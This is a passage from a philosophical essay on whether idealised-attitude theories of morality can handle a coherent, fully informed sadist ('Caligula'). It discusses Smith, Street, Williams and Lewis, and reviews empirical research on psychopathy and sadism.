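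Smith thought that we approve of someone's feelings when we imagine ourselves in his situation and find that we share them. Other people judge us in the same way, and we learn to see ourselves through their eyes. But we want to deserve their praise as well as receive it. Ben-Moshe gives the example of a child whose mother admires a drawing that his brother made. The praise may please him at first, but he will probably come to find it unsatisfying because she is mistaken about who drew it. Later, even praise for his own drawings may not be enough, since his mother is biased in his favour. He starts to care what a well-informed person with no stake in the matter would think. Smith called this imagined person the impartial spectator.

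The spectator may at first share his society's prejudices, but Ben-Moshe thinks he can outgrow them. His example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. Defenders of the slave trade claimed that Africans lacked modesty or family affection, and in a 1788 essay Newton denied this from his own experience. He also described what captives felt when they were forced aboard. Many had never seen the sea, and some expected to be eaten. Ben-Moshe uses the case to show how better information and sympathy can bring people whom a society has ignored within the scope of its impartiality, though he does not claim that Newton reached a fully universal point of view.

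This gives Ben-Moshe a reply to Enoch. In everyday life we already treat a spectator's approval as our first measure of whether someone has behaved well, and we correct for ignorance and bias. He argues that if approval sets the initial standard, it is reasonable to think that corrected approval sets the final one. A realist may still say that we make these corrections to find an independent truth, and Ben-Moshe does not claim to have ruled this out.

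He also accepts that his theory assumes a commitment to impartiality, but he thinks the assumption is modest because even slaveholders expected impartiality in disputes among themselves. People extend it to everyone later, as they discover that they had no good reason to exclude the others. It seems to me that an ordinary slaveholder could discover this, but a person who wants suffering for its own sake hasn't excluded anyone by mistake.

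Ben-Moshe considers whether the spectator himself could be cruel. He answers that the spectator is an imaginary person with only the traits Smith gives him, which are sufficient knowledge, impartiality and sympathy. Cruelty is not one of these traits, so the theory doesn't need an "otherwise normal" condition to exclude it.

Much then depends on sympathy, which for Smith means sharing other people's feelings, not necessarily being kind to them. A spectator watching Caligula torture someone could share the victim's agony or Caligula's delight. If he imagines how he himself would feel in Caligula's place, he will feel no delight, provided that he has ordinary human feelings, so this answer still relies on the condition that he be normal. If he imagines being Caligula, with Caligula's tastes, he will feel the delight and must then decide between it and the victim's agony. Impartiality requires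 him to give neither person special treatment, but that alone does not require him to side with the victim.

In the town after the fever, the cruel majority would not enjoy being tortured, so each would sometimes want a spectator who took the victim's side. A practice of mutual judgment could therefore give victims some protection even there, which is more than the statistical reading of "normal" could provide. But the ten might agree to protect only one another. To extend the protection to the other five, they would need some sympathy with them, and Ben-Moshe says that he includes sympathy because we already associate it with morality. He explains well why ordinary people should accept a thicker ideal than Firth's, but he has not derived that ideal from premises that Caligula shares.

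Ben-Moshe is least convincing about people who have no desire to deserve approval. He doubts that any adult without a disability lacks this desire. If some do, he says, we may not want to call them distinctively human, and we would not know what to make of applying moral standards to them. This excludes the psychopath in much the same way as "otherwise normal" did. It also seems unnecessary, because Anna can easily apply a moral standard to Victor if he tortures a stranger. The spectator's verdict on the torture does not depend on whether Victor cares about it. Victor's indifference matters only to his motivation. Ben-Moshe thinks people do what they believe is right because they desire to deserve approval, so if Victor has no such desire, the spectator's disapproval gives him no motive to stop.

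## The answer that accepts the result

Some philosophers see no need to keep Caligula out of their theories. They accept that if he were exactly as described, he would have reason to torture people, and they think this is much less damaging than it sounds. It sounds so bad partly because people confuse it with other claims. Four need separating:

- Caligula has reason to torture people.
- It is right for him to torture people.
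- The rest of us must let him.
- We cannot criticise him.

Sharon Street, Bernard Williams and David Lewis each hold a view on which Caligula could have reason to torture, or could at least be rational in doing so. None of them thinks we must let him or that we cannot criticise him. Whether torture would be right for him is more complicated.

### Reasons that depend on what you already value

On Street's view, a reason is always a reason for somebody. Hopster (2017) gives an everyday example in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*. When a song by Prince comes on, Johnny has a reason to turn up the volume, but Jackie, whose tastes differ, does not. A person's reasons depend on the ordinary facts and on their evaluative standpoint, which is everything they judge to be a reason for something.

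On this view, people can be mistaken about their reasons in many ways. Laura may think she has good reason to order bluefin tuna because she doesn't know that the species is endangered. Or she may know this, and believe that nobody should order endangered species, but forget it when she chooses. Or she may never have thought about it, because her parents always ordered tuna, although she wants to be someone who thinks about such things. In each case her own values count against the order, and another diner, Louis, may see this before she does.

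Human standpoints overlap a good deal, since people share an evolutionary history and many needs. Hopster suggests that everyone may agree that there is reason not to put your hand in a fire. But Street, as a Humean, thinks that no value is part of every possible standpoint, so agents with a different history could start from other values, correct all their mistakes, and end up with reasons very unlike ours. Caligula's judgment that he has reason to torture people passes every test that Laura's judgment fails, so Street's theory implies that he is correct.

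The theory also has trouble with people much more ordinary than Caligula. Hopster discusses an objection from Jaeger (2015) about a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now despises his old racism. The man will say that he had reason to give it up even then. On Street's theory, this is true only if something he valued at the time counted against it. Hopster replies that one of the man's values may well have counted against it. If none did, Hopster thinks it would be odd for the man to criticise his former self for missing a reason he could not have found.

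The first half of this reply is plausible, because real racists usually rely on false beliefs and make exceptions they can't defend. The second half is harder to accept, because a former racist normally thinks he was wrong about the people he hated, and he would not take this back if he learned that his hatred had been consistent.

### What an imaginary eccentric can teach us

Street calls figures like Caligula ideally coherent eccentrics, and the main lesson she draws from them is how little they resemble anyone we have met. She writes that an accurately imagined eccentric would look "more like an interesting visitor from another planet than a human being". As Hopster spells out, Caligula must know that other people will condemn and punish him, be able to think of many other ways to have fun, and still conclude that he has most reason to torture. A man who shared our history, society and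 knowledge would be unlikely to reach that conclusion without making a mistake.

The rarity of such people does not change what a theory implies about them, but their strangeness may give us a reason to distrust our reaction to the implication. Our intuitions about cruelty come from living among human beings. When a man we know enjoys hurting someone, we can usually assume that he also loves his sister, or would be ashamed if his friends found out, and so already has a reason to stop. We may be so used to assuming this that we continue to do so even after a philosopher tells us it is false of Caligula.

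Hopster adds experimental evidence from Sarkissian and colleagues (2011), who found that people tend to think there is a single right answer when a moral judgment concerns members of their own culture. They become more relativist as the people concerned become more foreign, up to aliens from outer space. If Caligula is more like an alien than a human being, ordinary moral thinking may not imply that he is mistaken.

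This evidence is suggestive at best. As Hopster says, nobody had tested cases like Caligula's. People's answers also vary with the issue. In a study by Wright and colleagues (2013), people treated the acceptability of abortion in the first three months as objective in only 15 per cent of cases. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was between 60 and 85 per cent. People would presumably treat torturing strangers for fun more like the bank robbery. People who are relaxed about an alien's moral opinions might also be less relaxed if they had to picture the alien's victim.

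According to *Objectivity and Truth*, Street also thinks that Caligula's reasons for valuing torture would probably seem less counterintuitive if we imagined him in full and vivid detail. Chappell's criticism of her other example, the man who does not mind pain on future Tuesdays, applies here too. The details that made the man seem sane had turned him into a different character. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* points out that if someone locked this man in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain.

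The same could happen to Caligula. If we picture him as a visitor from a species of hunters who regard the chase as sacred, he may seem less baffling, but he probably no longer wants suffering for its own sake. If we keep that aim fixed and add detail about what his victims go through, our reaction seems more likely to strengthen.

### Calling a man cruel without giving him a reason to stop

Bernard Williams had defended a similar view of reasons in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could motivate them to do it. Deliberation includes imagination, so it can produce motives they didn't expect. Williams called such reasons internal and doubted there were any others.

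Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to it. We naturally side with Owen and think his family is trying to bully him by talking about reasons. Williams thought people are generally doing something similar when they claim that someone has a reason unconnected with any of his motives.

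Realists can reply that Owen's family is wrong for a different reason. A military tradition may not be worth following, whereas a stranger's agony matters whatever Caligula thinks of it. This is a fair distinction, but the reply assumes that something can give a person a reason because it matters, even if no sound deliberation would lead him to care about it, and Williams denies this.

In *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1989), Williams imagines a man who treats his wife badly and, when told that he has a reason to be nicer to her, answers that he doesn't care. Suppose he really doesn't, and no amount of thinking would change that. Williams says that we can still call him selfish or brutal, and say that it would be better if he were nicer to her, but we can't truly say that he has a reason to be. Someone who insists that he does have a reason seems to be accusing him of irrationality,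 when his fault is brutality.

Williams is right about how we describe such people. Someone who reads about a torturer does not usually think first of flaws in his reasoning. "Cruel" is a serious criticism, and it can be true of Caligula even if it has no effect on him.

Williams conceded more about blame. He thought that blame often works through a person's wish to be respected by people he respects, and that it can thereby give him a reason he did not have before. Blame cannot work this way on someone who has no such wish. Williams said that we may regard such people as hopeless or dangerous, rather than as suitable people to blame.

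### Lewis on what "we" value

Lewis asked about value, not reasons. He defined value as what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, so much depends on what he meant by the verb "value" and by "ideal conditions".

In Lewis's theory, to value something is to want to want it. An addict may crave a drug and wish that he did not, so he desires the drug without valuing it. The ideal condition is full imaginative acquaintance, in which we imagine as completely as we can what the thing would be like and find out whether we would then want to want it. Lewis called the theory subjective because it explains value by our attitudes, but he denied that it makes whatever we think about value true. People often value things that they have not imagined properly.

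Caligula wants to torture people, is glad that he wants to, and has imagined it more thoroughly than most of us could bear to. If he is one of the "we" in Lewis's definition, his attitude counts.

Theories like Lewis's must address the possibility that people will not converge, which Egan (2012) identifies as a recurring problem in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*. If "we" meant all humans, and all of us had to agree, one Caligula could prevent kindness from being a value. Lewis took "we" to mean, roughly, the speaker and people like the speaker. So when Anna calls kindness a value, she is talking about people disposed as she is, and Caligula's attitude makes no difference. But if Caligula calls a stranger's agony a value, he is talking about himself and people like him, and he could be right too.

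Lewis did not welcome this result, but he thought that differences between people mainly draw attention to the objection from luck, which his theory faces anyway. His theory does not quite imply that other things would have been values if we had been disposed differently, but he admitted that it "comes too close for comfort".

A theory of value also doesn't settle by itself which acts are right. *What Would Lewis Do?* quotes Lewis's remark that "consequentialism is all wrong as everyday ethics". He therefore did not think that the right act in everyday life is simply the one with the most valuable results. The same paper describes his theory of rational action as fairly standard, since it holds that agents are rational insofar as they maximise expected value. Value here is measured by the agent's own desires, so Caligula could be entirely rational.

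| Claim | Street | Williams | Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caligula has reason to torture people. | Yes, if he is exactly as described. | Yes, if sound deliberation from his own motives leads to it. He may have no reason to stop. | Torture could be rational for him, given what he wants. |
| It is right for him to do it. | This does not follow, because moral reasons may differ from a person's reasons overall. | No. It is cruel, whatever his reasons. | This does not follow. He could truly call torture a value, speaking for people like himself. |
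| We must let him. | No. | No. | No. |
| We cannot criticise him. | No. We can condemn him. | No, although blame may be out of place. | No, although he may have made no mistake about his own values. |

Even if Caligula's values give him reason to torture people, ours give us good reason to protect his victims. It does not follow from his having such a reason that it would be wrong for us to interfere. Williams had already attacked this kind of inference in *Morality* (1972). Some people say that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and conclude that it is wrong for one society to interfere with another. But their conclusion uses "wrong" in a universal sense, which their premise rules out.

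In separate work, Lewis compared toleration to a treaty that opponents keep because each would lose more by fighting. We would gain very little from a treaty that left Caligula free to torture people.

### Does this change the subject?

A critic may object that the question was whether torture is wrong, and that Street has answered a different question about Caligula's reasons. She seems to accept that these are different questions. According to Angra Mainyu, a pseudonymous commenter on the blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, one of her lessons is to set aside our linguistic intuitions about strictly moral reasons, which may differ from a person's reasons overall. We could then say that torture is morally wrong and that Caligula has no reason to care.

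That is as coherent as Victor telling Anna that he knows torture is wrong but doesn't care. So the critic may have changed the subject first, by assuming that if an act is wrong, everyone must have a reason to avoid it.

Angra Mainyu objects that Street still has to explain what makes torture wrong. If its wrongness depends on someone's attitudes, eccentrics will again be a problem. His example is a species of aliens that hunts humans for sport. If its wrongness does not depend on anyone's attitudes, there are independent moral truths, even if nobody need have a reason to obey them. That conclusion would surprise an opponent of realism. Exapologist, who writes the blog, suggests making reasons relative to the species instead. Natural selection gave human beings certain basic evaluative judgments, and reasons that bind members of the species follow from those. But this does not help with a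 human Caligula who lacks those judgments.

Street could instead combine her theory of reasons with a theory on which the meaning of "wrong" depends on who is speaking. Anna could then truly call the torture wrong even if Caligula had reason to do it. This avoids independent moral truths, but Anna and Caligula may mean different things by "wrong" and so not actually disagree.

Hopster tries to recover some objectivity in another way. He argues that the more varied the standpoints from which a moral judgment follows, the more objective the judgment is. A ban on torturing strangers might follow from nearly every human standpoint, and a ban on eating bluefin tuna from fewer. He accepts that neither ban has to follow from every possible standpoint. In the most extreme cases, he says, it is most sensible not to regard a fully coherent eccentric as a moral agent.

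This answer has a drawback. Angra Mainyu compares a being who is not a moral agent to a shark or crocodile, only smarter. We would shoot a crocodile to save a child, but we wouldn't call it wicked, and most people want to call Caligula wicked. Williams's approach seems better here because it lets us call him cruel without first deciding whether he belongs to the moral community.

### What his victims are owed

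Suppose a woman survives Caligula's dungeon, and we tell her that he had reason to do what he did but that we disapprove. She could fairly say that this isn't enough. Our disapproval would not have freed her, and it sounds like a report about our feelings when she wants us to recognise what he did to her.

Street can offer the woman more than disapproval. One of her replies in *Objectivity and Truth* is that we would be within our rights to prevent Caligula from acting on his values. Our own values can also give us reason to punish him and to help the woman recover, and none of this requires his agreement.

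It is also unclear how much better a realist could protect her, since Caligula can ignore an independent moral fact as easily as he ignores us.

Realists can answer that they never promised to motivate Caligula. A reason can exist for someone who refuses to act on it, just as a patient who ignores his doctor still has the disease. On the realists' view, the woman can truly say that Caligula got something wrong. She may care a great deal about being able to say this, and on Street's view she can't.

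Dworkin's dispute with Street suggests a way to defend a realist claim on her own terms. Suppose Dworkin judges that he has a reason not to torture, and that he would have it even if all his other judgments opposed it. If this conviction withstands scrutiny from his other judgments, Street's test for a true judgment seems to support a realist claim. According to *Objectivity and Truth*, she replies that the conviction could not withstand that scrutiny, because Dworkin, like anyone else, can ask how he came by his moral judgments, and he would then face her Darwinian dilemma. Her defence therefore depends on that argument. A realist with a good answer to it could keep his conviction and use her own test against her.

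Bystanders raise a more serious worry for Street than Caligula does. Her assurances to the victim rely on other people having values that give them reason to step in. If nobody in a town cared about the prisoners, and nothing else they valued gave them a reason to help, then on Street's theory nobody would have a reason to open a prisoner's door. A realist could say that they all had one. The prisoner would be no safer if the realist were right, because people who did not care about her would be unlikely to care about a reason that was independent of their values. But she would be right to think that her neighbours were ignoring a reason to help her.

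## How closely real people match the example

Psychologists have studied people who share some of the coherent cruel person's characteristics, mostly in prisons. Their findings bear on the objection's first two premises, that such a person could exist and that he could keep his aim after full reflection. They don't bear on what a theory would imply about him or on whether torture is right.

### How psychologists measure psychopathy

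Most research on offenders uses the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Revisiting ‘The Psychopath Test’*, the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed the checklist in the late 1970s. A trained assessor interviews the person, usually reads his records, and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, such as superficial charm, callousness and impulsivity. Researchers usually count anyone who scores 30 or more out of 40 as a psychopath. Wonderly puts the average person's score at about 4.

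Researchers sort most of the items into two groups. Factor 1 covers a person's emotions and dealings with others, including shallow emotion, callousness and lack of empathy. Factor 2 covers an unstable and antisocial way of life.

No item on the checklist measures enjoyment of other people's pain. The checklist also gives a lot of weight to disorderly living, which Caligula might avoid. A patient, well-organised torturer who had never been in trouble could get full marks on all eight Factor 1 items and still score only 16. Conversely, full marks on 15 items add up to 30, so someone could in principle score nothing for callousness or lack of remorse and still count as a psychopath. That is probably rare, because the traits tend to occur together. Still, people who score over 30 do not necessarily resemble Caligula.

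Dan, a friend of the psychologist Elton McNeil, matches the example more closely in one respect. Denham (2011) retells his case in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*. Dan had a successful media career and was known as good company. When his best friend at high school died of leukaemia, everyone else at the funeral cried, and Dan noticed that he felt nothing. That night he decided that he wouldn't miss his parents if they died either, then rolled over and went to sleep. Dan seems to have reacted as Caligula would, learning something important about himself without wanting to change it. But McNeil describes a deceitful and indifferent man, and nothing in the story suggests that Dan wanted his friend to suffer.

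### A category or a matter of degree?

*Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* puts people with high levels of psychopathic traits at about 1 per cent of the general population, and Wonderly's figure is slightly lower. *Psychopathy and dangerousness* gives an estimate of 25 per cent for prisoners. The figures depend heavily on the test. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined studies of the general adult population and estimated 4.5 per cent overall, but only 1.2 per cent in the studies that used the PCL-R.

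They also depend on where researchers draw the line. *Psychopathy and dangerousness* reports evidence that psychopathy is a continuum and not a distinct category. If so, the cut-off of 30, like the threshold for high blood pressure, may be useful to doctors, but a man who scores 29 is not a different kind of person from one who scores 31. Nummenmaa et al. (2021) measured psychopathic traits in 100 people who had never been convicted of a crime and found that these traits varied among them too.

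This supports Virge's complaint that Yudkowsky wrote as if psychopaths and everyone else formed two separate groups. It also suggests that many callous people have some concern for others, though much less than usual. It doesn't follow that everyone has some, because a continuum can run down to zero.

In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that psychopathic offenders are not meaningfully more dangerous than other offenders, or psychologically different from them, and that courts should stop using psychopathy assessments. If he is right, philosophers who cite "the psychopath" as a distinct type of mind are relying on a label that explains very little.

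However, he compares psychopaths with other criminals, who may also be more callous than average. The two groups could be very alike and still both differ from people outside prison. The objection also doesn't depend on the diagnosis, because Dan would not miss his parents even if psychologists stopped using it.

### Do psychopaths know that cruelty is wrong?

In 1995 James Blair tested whether psychopaths can distinguish moral rules from conventions. Most children can do this from about age three. They say it would be fine to talk in class without raising your hand if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would be wrong even with the teacher's permission.

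Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, points out how small Blair's study was. It included ten psychopaths, all white men held in a treatment facility, and six failed to distinguish moral from conventional wrongs as other people do. They tended to say that breaking a convention was also wrong whatever anyone in authority said, whereas Blair had expected them to treat hitting someone as a mere breach of convention.

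Blair proposed that the men wanted to seem reformed so that they would be released sooner. This is plausible, but it makes the result hard to interpret. Levy (2013) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that one could also take the men at their word and conclude that psychopaths regard all rules as moral ones.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the incentive to seem virtuous. They gave 109 offenders a list of transgressions and told them that exactly half were wrong regardless of the rules. The offenders had to say which half, so they could not condemn everything. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. The researchers concluded that there is too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

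Levy thinks this conclusion is premature because the new instructions changed the question. Blair had asked the men what they thought was wrong, whereas Aharoni and his colleagues were in effect asking what most people think is wrong. An anthropologist can predict which foods a community will call unclean without believing that any food is unclean. Telling the offenders how many items belonged in each half also made the task easier. The total psychopathy score did not predict mistakes, but the part of it that measures emotional deficits did.

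Other results are just as mixed. According to Sackris, every later attempt to replicate Blair's finding failed. Levy describes a study that partly supports it, in which young offenders with high psychopathy scores could tell moral transgressions from conventional ones but could not reliably use the test of whether an authority could permit them. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders judged accidental harms unusually leniently. But Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020) reviewed 25 years of research in *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) psychopaths dangerous, untreatable, and without conscience?*, and Sackris quotes their conclusion that diagnosed psychopaths seem "equally capable compared with controls" of making moral judgments.

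Psychopaths probably know which acts other people call wrong, but it is much less clear whether they themselves believe those acts are wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a similar gap among 102 students. Those with more psychopathic traits differed from the others in what they said they would do in a moral dilemma, but not in what they judged acceptable.

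A psychopath may have failed to learn that hurting people is worse than breaking a dress code, or he may know this and not care. In either case he wouldn't be very different from Caligula, who also knows that people call torture wrong. But in the first case idealised reflection could begin by correcting his mistake, while in the second he has no such mistake to correct.

Sackris doubts that anyone could have a purely moral deficit. He argues that the brain has no separate faculty for moral judgment, so nothing could impair moral judgment alone. He also doesn't think dulled emotions could explain such a deficit, because people use their feelings to make all sorts of decisions, so a psychopath with dulled emotions should also have trouble deciding what to eat or wear.

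This is a good argument against the idea that psychopaths are "colour-blind" to morality, as the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described them. It is less effective against the idea that they don't care. A man could have plenty of feelings about his dinner and none about a stranger's pain. Some of Blair's later work suggests something like this. In 1997 he and his colleagues measured how much 18 psychopathic men sweated when they looked at pictures. The men responded less than other prisoners to crying faces, but just as much to a coiled snake or a shark's mouth.

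### Feeling another person's pain

If psychopaths were unable to respond to other people's pain, effort would not help them do so. Harma Meffert and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other participants. Each lay in a brain scanner and watched short films of hands interacting, such as one hand slapping another. According to Medical Xpress (2013), the researchers then showed the films again and told participants to empathise with one of the actors and try to feel what that person felt. Finally, the researchers did similar things to the participants' own hands to find out which brain regions responded when they experienced the interactions themselves.

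The psychopathic offenders used these regions less than the other participants did when they were simply watching, but the difference became much smaller when they were trying to empathise. Meffert and her colleagues inferred that psychopaths can respond to other people's experiences but less often do so spontaneously.

Brain activity is indirect evidence of what someone feels, and *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes this reading of the experiment as somewhat speculative. A psychopath who tries to empathise might only be working out what the other person feels. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, tried to avoid this problem by asking people to intensify their own emotions. They showed unpleasant pictures to 67 offenders on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. Before each picture,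 they told the offender to view it naturally or to increase or decrease his emotional response.

When participants watched naturally, the high scorers had less activity than the others in most of the brain regions involved in emotion. When participants tried to increase their response, activity rose in every group, and so did the offenders' ratings of how strongly they felt. This makes it more likely that the high scorers were feeling something. But a man can make himself feel more disgusted or frightened by a picture without feeling any more sympathy for the person in it.

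In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) examined people's reactions to their own pain separately from their reactions to someone else's. They scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, while the men looked at photographs of hands and feet in everyday accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. The men had to imagine some of the accidents happening to themselves and others happening to someone else.

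When the high scorers imagined the accident happening to themselves, they had a strong response in the brain regions usually involved in empathy for pain, and in some of these regions it was stronger than the low scorers' response. When they imagined it happening to someone else, their response in several of the same regions was weaker than the low scorers'. They had been explicitly told to imagine another person's situation, so Decety's results give less reason for optimism than Meffert's. The instructions differed slightly, though, because Meffert's participants had to try to share a feeling, while Decety's only had to imagine an event happening to somebody else.

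If these findings are right, the psychopaths in the scanner knew what a crushed finger was like and were not much moved by the thought of another person having one, as Caligula is supposed to be. But some psychopaths may know less than he does. Wonderly quotes a rapist with a high score on the PCL-R who could not understand why his victims found fear so unpleasant: "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." Extrapolation would correct his mistake about what his victims went through, but it might not make him care.

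### Enjoying another person's pain

When the high scorers in Decety's study imagined someone else in pain, they also had more activity than the low scorers in the ventral striatum, a region involved in anticipating rewards. This activity was greater in men with higher Factor 1 scores. Decety and his colleagues suggest that psychopaths may find other people's distress pleasurable or exciting, rather than merely being indifferent to it.

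This is only weak evidence that the prisoners took pleasure in suffering. The correlation with Factor 1 was 0.21, so differences in those scores accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in the response. The ventral striatum also responds to many things besides pleasure in suffering. And the prisoners were only looking at photographs, so the study did not test whether they would hurt someone if they had the chance.

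In a study of sadism, Erin Buckels and colleagues (2013) offered participants a choice of unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping someone else kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or putting a hand in ice-cold water. Those who chose killing dropped live bugs, which had names such as Muffin, into a machine that made a crunching sound, though a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. A little over a quarter of the participants chose this job. They had the highest average scores on a questionnaire about sadism, and the more sadistic among them reported enjoying the task more.

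In a second experiment, participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. Those who scored high on sadism, psychopathy or narcissism were more willing than others to do this when it was easy. But when participants had to complete a boring task to earn each chance to hurt the opponent, only sadism predicted whether they would do the task. Psychopathy and sadism therefore seem to involve different motives. A callous man may hurt people who are in his way, or when it takes no effort, whereas a sadist will go to some trouble to do it.

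David Chester and colleagues (2019) asked how aggression feels to sadistic people. In eight studies with 2,255 participants altogether, more sadistic people were more aggressive, both towards people who had provoked them and people who had not. They felt more pleasure while being aggressive, but only if they thought their target was suffering. Afterwards they felt worse than before.

The finding that participants' pleasure depended on the target's suffering is the closest any of these studies comes to Caligula. But Caligula would turn down a drug that gave him the same pleasure without a victim, and nobody offered the participants one. They may have wanted the suffering only as a means to a good mood. If so, it was a poor means, because they felt bad afterwards, and a fully informed sadist might look for a better one. Or they may have wanted the suffering itself. Their feeling bad afterwards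 could reflect either guilt or disappointment that the suffering was over.

Subjecting someone to a burst of noise in a laboratory is also much milder than torture. Most of these participants were ordinary people who presumably loved their families and would have been ashamed to injure anyone seriously, so they had plenty of other values that conflicted with their cruelty. The Caligula example requires someone with the sadist's motive and a more complete lack of concern for others than sadists usually have.

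### Early brain damage and autism

Some people lose much of their ordinary social behaviour after an injury to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two young adults who had been injured in this way before they were 16 months old. Both had normal intelligence and had grown up in stable homes, but they stole, lied and neglected other people's needs, and neither seemed to feel guilt. Patients injured as adults often behave badly too, but they can usually still explain what morality requires, whereas these two reasoned about moral problems like much younger children.

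The cases suggest that an injury in infancy can prevent a person from ever acquiring ordinary moral concern, even with a good upbringing. But neither patient is an example of a coherent cruel person, since both were impulsive and planned badly, and neither seems to have had a settled aim of making others suffer. Two patients are also a very small sample, and not every serious injury has this effect. Sackris mentions a case study of a person whose limbic system, a set of brain structures important for emotion, was completely destroyed, but whose conception of morality was unaffected.

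Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling, but unlike psychopaths they are not typically callous, and many care a great deal about treating people properly. Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that this counts against the view that moral concern must come from empathy. She noted that some autistic people work out explicit rules for dealing with others and follow them conscientiously. In her view, they are moved by a concern to do what there is reason to do, and psychopaths lack this concern.

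If Kennett is right, someone who lacks empathy might still come to care about others in another way. But "empathy" covers at least two abilities, recognising what someone feels and being moved by it. Autistic people mainly have trouble with the first, and many are upset by another person's distress once they know about it. Psychopaths are often good at recognising feelings but are little moved by them. Autism therefore shows that people can be morally concerned without being good at recognising what others feel. It is weaker evidence that someone who has never been moved by other people's suffering could come to care about it through reasoning. He would need to care about having good reasons, and to think that a stranger's pain provides one.

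Autism also complicates the interpretation of Meffert's experiment. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people's brains, too, can respond fairly normally to others' experiences when researchers tell them to empathise, and less normally without that instruction. If psychopaths and autistic people share this pattern, it cannot by itself explain why psychopaths are callous. An explanation must also cover why psychopaths so seldom want to use an ability that both groups have.

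### Damage or an evolved strategy?

Early injuries show that damage can produce something like psychopathy, but it doesn't follow that most psychopaths are damaged. Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that some psychopaths are following a strategy that natural selection has preserved because it works while it is rare, like cheating in a trusting society. She thought that a small number of people, "primary sociopaths", inherit a temperament that makes them unresponsive to guilt and sympathy, while "secondary sociopaths" turn to cheating because their circumstances give them little chance of succeeding honestly.

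In *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, Blair and Morton (1995) complained that Mealey had not explained what goes on in a sociopath's mind, so it was unclear how evolution led to the behaviour. They also took her to assume that children learn morality through punishment, which they thought research on child development had shown to be false.

Lesleigh Pullman and colleagues (2021) tested the two theories indirectly. People whose brains developed abnormally are more likely to be left-handed or ambidextrous, so if psychopathy is a disorder of development, psychopaths should be right-handed less often than other people. Across 16 studies, they found no overall difference in handedness between people with high and low psychopathy scores. Offenders who scored higher on the interpersonal and emotional traits tended to be right-handed more often, while those who scored higher on antisocial behaviour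 tended to be right-handed less often.

This counts against one version of the damage theory but only modestly supports Mealey's. Damage need not affect handedness, and a trait can be neither damage nor a successful strategy. We also can't learn from handedness whether psychopathy becomes less advantageous as it spreads, which is one of the tests that Tooby and Cosmides set. The evidence that psychopathy is a continuum fits poorly with any theory in which a single genetic switch produces a distinct type, though selection could instead preserve a range of temperaments.

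Brain scans have not settled the matter. Nummenmaa et al. found that 19 violent offenders with psychopathic traits had lower grey matter density in part of the frontal lobe than 19 other men. A review that Sackris cites found reductions in two prefrontal regions, but it covered only seven studies, and all of their psychopathic participants had a history of substance abuse, which can itself affect the brain. Two larger reviews of brain activity had 16 studies in common but disagreed about which regions were abnormal. Larsen's *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* reviews three decades of scanning research and finds no clear evidence of a brain abnormality in psychopathic people.

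Even if brain scans reliably showed a difference between psychopaths and other people, that difference need not be damage. Evolved strategies depend on the brain as much as disorders do, so someone with an inherited talent for cheating might also have an unusual scan.

Whether psychopathy is a disorder or an evolved strategy matters mainly to theorists who restrict their claims to people with healthy or "neurologically intact" minds, because that restriction might not exclude psychopaths who are following an evolved strategy. The question matters less to the objection itself, since we can't infer from either origin what a psychopath would want after reflection.

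### Why the evidence cannot rule Caligula out

None of these studies describes a person who clearly matches the example. The offenders are often callous but impulsive, and seldom especially sadistic. The laboratory participants who enjoy hurting others have ordinary attachments and feel worse afterwards. This is some reason to think coherent cruel people are very rare.

Studying a sample of people cannot show that nobody matches the example. Suppose researchers examined 3,000 randomly chosen adults and found no match. If the true proportion were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is one in a thousand. The researchers could therefore be fairly confident that the proportion was no higher than one in a thousand, but that proportion would amount to several million adults worldwide. A well-organised Caligula would also be unlikely to volunteer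 for a study, or to answer honestly if he did.

The first premise is only that such a person *could* exist, so a real example would prove it, but failing to find one would not refute it. If anything, the research makes the premise easier to believe. Dan lacked concern for others and was at ease with himself, some sadists will work for the chance to hurt people, and many cruel people plan well. No known law of psychology prevents one person from having all these characteristics.

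The second premise is harder to test, because none of the prisoners whose brains have been scanned has reflected under ideal conditions. A psychopath who misunderstands fear or cannot plan more than a few days ahead might stop being cruel if he became wiser, or he might only become more skilled at cruelty. We cannot tell which from his present answers to a questionnaire. Evidence of psychopaths who became kinder as they learned more would make it less likely that human cruelty usually survives reflection, but it would be evidence only about human beings.

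## Whether reflection could change a person who lacks empathy

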